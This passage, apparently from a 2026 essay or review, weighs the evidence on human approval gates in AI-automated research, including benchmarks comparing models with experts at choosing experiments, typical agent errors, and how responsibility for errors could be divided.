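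*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a log of approvals alone can't show whether an approval gate works. A lab could test the gate by occasionally planting an error in a study, seeing whether the researcher finds it, and then removing it. This would measure each gate's detection rate, and the surprises might keep people alert.

### When human approval makes decisions worse

Requiring human approval gives a person the final say, which helps only if the person adds something to the AI's judgement. The best evidence from before AI agents is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

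The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, combining them improved on both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse, by 0.54. One of the experiments they reviewed shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
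| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Combinations of people and AI did worst on tasks that required choosing among fixed options, as most approval gates do. The AI systems in these experiments are now far out of date, but the pattern implies that a gate that improves decisions today may make them worse once the AI becomes better than the person at making them.

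Language models may already outperform human experts at at least one important kind of research decision. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The person or model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

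This is strong evidence that choosing experiments is not naturally a human job. If the same were true in social science, a researcher who overruled an agent's choice of the next experiment would usually slow the work down.

Several features of the test limit how far its results apply. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so the models didn't have to decide what was worth studying. Every attempt could also be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the level of the experts, who had been able to see the scores. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance.

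Social science rarely has such a score. In the insurance study, the estimates looked usable until someone took the trends seriously.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Neither the models' nor the experts' submissions contained a genuinely new component.

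There is less evidence on steering a whole project. Queen and colleagues tested their system on predicting the effects of protein mutations, with and without a scientist choosing the hypotheses. The version with a scientist did better on 134 of 217 datasets. But the two versions also had different models and research budgets, so the scientist may not account for all of the difference.

### The judgements left to researchers

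Choosing research questions still seems like a good use of human time. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that human-written economics papers beat papers by the automated Zurich project in about 83% of comparisons, and it identifies ideas as the bottleneck. Language models judged those comparisons, and the gap may have narrowed since the AI papers were written in early 2026 or before. Even if models start proposing better questions, someone has to decide which ones matter to the people who fund the research or are affected by its results.

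These choices are also hard to check because experts disagree about them. Researchers at Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, looking for pairs on which people agreed. Even so, they estimate that a researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. If one person decides whether a study goes ahead, the outcome depends partly on who that person is. For an expensive or consequential study, two people could decide separately and then discuss any disagreement.

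A human should also judge whether each variable means what the study says it means. In a genetics project, Queen and colleagues' system sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, so that all genes starting with "CD" counted as related. The code ran, but the grouping made no biological sense, and the error compromised the conclusion of that round. A similar error in social science would be treating two survey questions as the same measure because their labels look alike. An expert can spot this in seconds, but only by looking at the definition as well as the result.

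The causal argument needs the most attention because it had the highest failure rate in HLER, at 35%, even with a gate devoted to it. More sophisticated statistics don't help if the data contain no credible comparison, as the study of retirement and insurance shows. Before approving a strategy, the researcher could write down what else might explain the expected result and which pattern in the data would rule that out. This takes more effort than clicking "approve" and leaves a record that others can judge.

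People may make these judgements better with an AI than alone. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tested several models on four published papers with known errors, and concluded that a competent person with a leading model can outperform current peer review. The models could not yet do the job by themselves, though models have improved since. The economist who ran the test already knew where the errors were, which makes it easier to ask the right follow-up questions.

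### Who answers for an error

Under current publishing rules, a paper's authors are responsible for it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that authorship rules exclude AI tools and require authors to disclose any use of them. Zhu and colleagues cite accountability as a reason for having a human decide whether to publish. If the researcher had approved the insurance paper, they would have been responsible for its false causal claim, no matter which agent wrote it.

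A person can sign off on a study without checking it. Emami and colleagues cite a review that found 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted after peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They consider review at the end of the process inadequate and recommend examining logs and code along the way.

It would help to divide responsibility for an automated study before the work starts. The person who approves each stage can answer for that decision if they had the time and records to make it properly. They can't reasonably answer for a hidden bug in fixed code they had no chance to inspect, so that code needs a named maintainer, who must also tell every affected study's authors when an error is found. If a lab asks one person to make 60 approval decisions a day, whoever set that workload shares responsibility for what the person misses.
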